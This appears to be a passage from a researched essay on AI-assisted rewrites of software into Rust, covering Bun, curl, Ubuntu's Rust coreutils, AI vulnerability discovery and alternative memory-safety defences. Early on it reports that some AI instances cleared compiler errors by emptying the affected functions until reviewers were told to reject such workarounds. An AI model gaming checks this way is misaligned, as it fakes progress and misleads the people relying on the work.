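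The first attempt failed within minutes because the instances were undoing each other's work with version-control commands, which Sumner then banned. Later the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some instances dealt with them by emptying the affected functions. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

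Bun's own tests then showed what still needed fixing. In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. On May 14 every test passed on all six platforms. The Linux run included about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million individual checks. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year for the same work.

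He chose a nearly line-by-line port so that the team would recognize its own code, and left idiomatic Rust for later. About 4% of the code is in unsafe blocks, most of which are a single line that calls a C library or uses a pointer from C++. Bun still contains large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine, which the port did not make safer.

The team found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified example:

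```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&file)? == expected);
```

An assertion stops the program if a condition is false. Evaluating this assertion's condition also adds a file to the list that Bun watches for changes. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates the condition in every build. Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside its parentheses, so Bun never added the file and live reloading broke for some projects. Testing debug builds could not have revealed the error because they still added the file.

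Another regression involved a list of long filenames that grows in blocks. The Zig version used blocks of 2,048 entries, but Claude left a placeholder of 64 in the Rust version. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, low enough for real projects to reach. Near that limit, the program used an index one too high, a bug that was also in the Zig code. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks and would have written past the end of the array. The Rust version crashed instead, because its bounds check stopped the write before it could corrupt memory.

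### Kelley's criticism and the release of Bun 1.4

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, responded a day after Sumner's post. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version, and argues that the team could have achieved the same gains in speed and size without leaving Zig. Kelley has a stake in the dispute, since Bun was a prominent Zig project and donated to Zig's foundation.

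His question about the tests is a good one, but compiler checks partly address it. Many of the bugs that the Zig tests missed were memory errors, which the compiler rules out in safe Rust whether or not a test covers them. It does not rule out logic errors such as the `debug_assert!` regression. "Unreviewed" is too strong if AI review counts as review. Sumner says he read much of the code himself, but he does not claim to have read all of it.

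Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, shipped on August 20, 2026. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release starts about twice as fast on Linux and uses 13 to 48% less memory in server tests. Much of the improvement came from changes to memory management and garbage collection that had little to do with the programming language, which supports Kelley's last point.

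By then the Rust code had been in use for two months inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Willison (2026), a software developer, found a preview of version 1.4 in his installation. Prisma, a database company, ran the new version in production and found it behaved better than the old one under the conditions it tested. Prisma adds that the unsafe code still needs auditing and that people need to review the translation in pieces small enough to reason about.

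### What 100 million lines would cost

The table applies the AI costs of four rewrites to The Great Refactor's target, for which its budget allows $5 million of AI services.

| Rewrite | AI cost per line | Cost of 100 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | 31 cents | $31 million |
| curl, a file-transfer tool | 4.6 cents | $4.6 million |
| libgit2 example, before repairs | 2.3 cents | $2.3 million |
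| Momeu's 12 small projects | 0.6 cents | $0.6 million |

The price of Bun's translation includes having two AI instances review every change and making repairs until a huge test suite passed, whereas the libgit2 figure covers only producing code that compiled and then crashed. If careful translation costs as much as Bun's did, the project would need about six times its AI allowance. That would raise the total budget from $98 million to $124 million, which a funder could probably accept.

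Human time is much harder to estimate. At the rate of Intel's libgit2 repairs, fixing 100 million lines would take about 7,100 hours, or about four person-years, compared with 800 person-years for people to review every line. The lower figure is realistic only if tests can find nearly all the mistakes. Bun had an unusual advantage because its tests were in TypeScript and ran unchanged on the new version. Many C libraries instead have tests written in C against their internal functions. AI can write new tests, but a test that records what the old program does will also preserve its bugs.

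Even with its advantages, Bun took 14 weeks to go from a passing test suite to a stable release, though the team also added features during that time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub worked in smaller steps, porting over 800,000 lines of TypeScript in 14.5 weeks through 128 separate sets of changes, with human review. GitHub's pace was about 7,900 lines a day, a sixth of Bun's during its port, and each set of changes still averaged more than 6,000 lines. In *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) sees the same pattern in Anthropic's move of a major service from Python to Rust, where generating the code was becoming easier than proving that it worked.

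## Would rewriting code help defenders against attackers who use AI?

Bradley and Sastry argue that cheap AI can shift the balance towards defenders. With patching alone, defenders must find each bug, write a fix and get users to install it before an attacker finds the bug. Translation into Rust removes most of a program's memory errors at once, including those that nobody has found yet. If translation becomes nearly free, defenders can remove these errors before the software reaches its users, leaving fewer for attackers with better search tools to find.

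The paper predicts that attackers will respond by switching to other methods, such as tricking employees into revealing passwords. The benefit of rewriting code therefore depends on how many of the bugs AI can find are memory errors, and on whether there is an easier way to remove them.

### What AI finds in existing code

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large companies early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could search their own and open-source software for vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old.

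The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The model found it during a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years, the model found a 16-year-old buffer overflow that would be hard to exploit.

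The bugs in this account are mainly memory errors, partly because of how the researchers worked. They searched critical systems, which are mostly written in C and C++. They also had experience with memory errors and could confirm each one automatically with a standard tool.

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) provides a later and larger sample. By November 2, 2026, it counted 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 open-source projects. Of the 95 public CVE records it listed, 65 (68%) are for accesses outside a block of memory or to memory already released. That is close to the familiar 70%, and again most of the projects are in C or C++. The records for web programs such as Mastodon and Joomla are for other kinds of bugs.

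Even in C code, some of the worst findings had nothing to do with memory. Seven of the 13 records for wolfSSL, an encryption library, are for mistakes in the cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one of them would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Translating the code faithfully into Rust would not have fixed that bug.

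AI models have also found memory errors in code written in memory-safe languages. Carlini and colleagues describe one in the unsafe code of a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. The dashboard includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor written in Rust, and a use-after-free in a Rust file of Suricata, a network monitor written in C and Rust. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how much Rust the models searched, but they suggest that the unsafe blocks in a translated library will need continued scrutiny.

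### Does old code still deserve to be left alone?

Google's advice against rewriting old code relies on its finding that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, but AI search may reveal bugs that earlier methods missed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in a decade of public records. From July to October 2026, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025. But outside the Linux kernel, the age of the code is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

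Most of this increase was part of a general surge in new CVE records, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share of old bugs among the dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Few records list the tool that found the bug, so Lbath and colleagues could not determine how much of the surge came from AI.

Both old and new code seem to have contained more vulnerabilities than earlier reports suggested. If better search quadrupled the number of bugs people can find in code of every age, five-year-old code would still have about one-seventh as many as new code, by Google's shorter lifetime estimate. It would therefore still make sense to start with new code. But rewriting the old code would prevent four times as many vulnerabilities as before, which weakens the case for leaving it alone, especially if it handles untrusted data and nobody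 is searching it for bugs.

### The case of curl

The best argument against a rewrite comes from curl, a file-transfer tool and library that Daniel Stenberg has maintained for decades. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl between January and mid-November 2026. A memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of them (17.3%). If that share applied to all the code in The Great Refactor, and the proposal's other assumptions held, its estimated saving would fall from $2 billion to about $500 million.

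This count weights every vulnerability equally. Stenberg does not give the severity of the 14, and if they include the worst of the year, a rewrite would have prevented more than 17.3% of the harm. But according to Lbath and colleagues, he found that most of the new reports are of low or medium severity.

Curl is also exceptionally well tested. Memory errors often cause crashes, which automated tools detect, whereas a program that trusts the wrong certificate keeps running normally. Years of testing may therefore have removed a larger share of curl's memory errors than of its other bugs. In a neglected image parser, memory errors could make up a share much closer to the 68% in Anthropic's records.

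Two AI rewrites of curl appeared in 2026. The developers of one reported spending $8,600, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, counted 340,000 lines of Rust in place of 185,000 lines of C. The work took a little over three weeks, during which the curl project merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes and a few fixes for vulnerabilities. The Rust rewrites had none of these changes.

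Stenberg thinks writing the code once was never the hard part. The AI could draw on years of published curl code, detailed documentation and thousands of tests, all of which exist because a community kept improving the program. He acknowledges that an AI could also translate the roughly 11 changes curl receives each day, but somebody would have to check them in a code base 84% larger than the original.

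One reader replied that 17% was a good reason to rewrite, and that a stricter language makes developers less afraid of ambitious changes. Stenberg answered that good architecture, tests and tools are what reduce that fear, and that the curl project had never held back a feature because of C.

His figures are a good reason not to replace curl, but they are weaker evidence against The Great Refactor, which would prioritize widely used libraries with few maintainers.

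### What the audit of Ubuntu's Rust tools found

Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, switched most of its basic command-line tools, which copy, sort and delete files, from the GNU project's C programs to a Rust version called uutils in release 25.10. Volunteers wrote uutils from scratch, starting long before AI could translate C.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security firm Zellic to audit rust-coreutils. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues from two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, quotes Zellic's summary of the first round, which lists 73 findings, seven of them critical and eleven high-impact. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, counts 44 CVEs.

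None of the 44 was a memory error, according to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by a Rust consultancy. The GNU tools had at least nine between 2021 and 2026. The consultancy adds that the audit doesn't prove there are none in the Rust code, and that GNU's tools are 40 years old. Still, Rust appears to have prevented the bugs it is supposed to prevent. The rewrite had many others:

- **Races:** A tool checks a file by name and then uses the same name to change it. Another user can swap the file in between, so a tool running with administrator rights may overwrite the wrong one. This was the largest group.
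- **Late permissions:** A tool creates a private directory that others can open, and restricts access a moment later.
- **Text conversion:** `comm`, which compares two files, replaced any bytes that were not valid text and so corrupted its output.
- **Lost errors:** When `chmod` changed the permissions of many files, it reported success if the last change had worked, even if earlier ones had failed.
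- **Different behaviour:** GNU's `kill -1` expects the user to name a process. The Rust version tried to stop every process it could see.

Rust may even have made the races more likely. The simplest file functions in its standard library take a file's name and look it up again on every call, while C programmers more naturally open a file once and keep using the same handle.

An AI that translates the GNU code directly might preserve more of its precautions than programmers who start from scratch would. But differential fuzzing would probably miss race conditions, because a tool with one gives the correct output unless someone interferes at the right moment. The Great Refactor would need reviewers who look specifically for such bugs, which makes its small allowance for human review a bigger problem.

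Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its long-term release of April 2026 because of race conditions in the Rust versions. Funk found three of the reported bugs still present in an up-to-date installation, though he warns that, as a contributor to the GNU tools, he may overestimate the bugs' effect. *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (Johnsson, 2026) set out a plan in May to switch the remaining tools to the Rust versions for version 26.10. During development, Ubuntu went back to GNU's `cp` at one point because the Rust version handled a combination of options differently and broke the building of system images (Linuxiac, *Ubuntu Reverts Rust cp After It Breaks Live Image Builds*). The uutils developers have continued to repair the tools, and a later version has less unsafe code (Heise, *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0*).

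### Other uses of the same effort

| Approach | What it stops | Main cost | Who maintains the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI translation into Rust | Most memory errors | Checking the translation and persuading users to switch | People who know Rust |
| AI patches to existing code | Any kind of bug, if the AI finds it | Reviewing every patch | Current maintainers |
| Fil-C, a safer C compiler | Out-of-bounds accesses and use-after-free | Programs often run 1.5 to 4 times slower | Current maintainers, plus the compiler's developers |
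| Bounds-checking extensions to C | Out-of-bounds accesses | Annotating the code, and usually a few percent of speed | Current maintainers |
| CHERI, a processor design | Out-of-bounds accesses, and use-after-free with extra software | New processors | Current maintainers, plus chip and system makers |
| Formal verification | Whatever the specification excludes | Writing specifications and proofs | People who can update the proofs |

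One alternative to rewriting code is to have AI repair it. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues. CodeMender tests whether a patch removes the cause of the bug and whether it breaks anything else. OpenAI reports that a similar system for its partners had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes.

Project Glasswing gives some idea of what such tools do for companies that own the code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the first companies in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access. The companies with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these companies' vulnerabilities within a month, and that share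 fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The number exploited did not change, so the lower share may mostly reflect the larger number of disclosures. Anthropic also chose the companies, all of which are large and American. Still, attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures.

Volunteers have had more trouble keeping up with vulnerability reports. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports they received in bulk. On Anthropic's dashboard, 629 of 5,087 reported vulnerabilities (12%) had a patch, and Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down. Translating their libraries into a memory-safe language removes memory errors without anyone having to assess each one, but a maintainer with no time to review a ten-line patch is unlikely to have time to review a new version of the whole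 library.

Safer compilers and hardware can protect existing code without a translation that has to be checked. Filip Pizlo's Fil-C compiles ordinary C with run-time checks and a garbage collector, and stops the program at a memory error. The source code needs little or no change, but every library the program uses must also be recompiled. The program runs more slowly, which may be acceptable for a small parser or a rarely used network service.

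Apple's bounds-checking extension to the Clang compiler is faster but requires more work from programmers. A programmer declares a pointer as `char *__counted_by(len) buf`, for example, and the compiler adds checks that accesses stay within `len` bytes. In the Heartbleed code, such a check would have stopped the copy if the request's pointer had been annotated with the correct length. AI could add many of these annotations, and a reviewer would have far less to read than in a full translation. The C++ standard library has similar checks, and Google reported in 2024 that turning them on slowed its services by 0.3% on average.

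CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, stores bounds with each pointer and has the processor enforce them. It can protect large C programs with few source changes, but it requires new hardware, so it can't protect machines in use today.

Formal verification could also exclude logic errors, if the specification covers them. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor's report that AI-assisted proofs showed 239 entry points in 123 libraries cannot crash on inputs up to a limited size. Verified systems have mostly failed where they meet unverified code. Another option is to delete code that nobody needs. In OpenSSH, a remote-login program, one vendor used AI to remove a fifth of the code that an attacker can reach without logging in.

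Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and found strong evidence only for memory-safe languages. That evidence comes from Android and mostly concerns new code, so it does not show that translating old code is better than adding checks to it. For neglected C libraries, it would be sensible to try a safer compiler first, then translate those that are too exposed to rely on it or run too slowly with it.

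### Who would maintain and install the Rust versions?

If a library's maintainers accept a Rust translation, they have to work in a language that many of them don't know. If they refuse, the translators must keep a separate version, called a fork, up to date themselves. The curl rewrites fell about 200 fixes behind in three weeks. A library that changes a few times a year would be much easier to keep up with, which is another reason to start with libraries that rarely change. The proposal's grants could pay maintainers to learn Rust, but the grants end after five years.

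The Rust code also includes other people's code. In the discussion below Ubuntu's post, a reader counted 409 bundled dependencies in the source package of the Rust tools and asked whether anyone had audited them. Each one needs updates and could contain a vulnerability or malicious code.

Linux distributors can move millions of users to a new version without asking each of them, as Ubuntu did. Many other systems change slowly or never. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that companies may need more than six months to patch desktop software on 90% of their machines. They also cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

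Preventing vulnerabilities matters more when companies are slow to install updates. Once a company has installed a Rust version, it no longer needs an emergency patch for each memory error in the old C code. Attackers also study patches to learn about the bugs they fix, and in demonstrations AI models have turned public fixes into working attacks within hours. Attackers learn less about a vulnerability when translation removes it along with hundreds of others.

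But a company has to install the Rust version first. An operator who puts off small patches for fear of stopping a factory will be even more reluctant to replace an entire library. Some routers and industrial controllers no longer receive updates, so they won't get a Rust version either. Their owners can replace them or isolate them from the network, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well isolation works.
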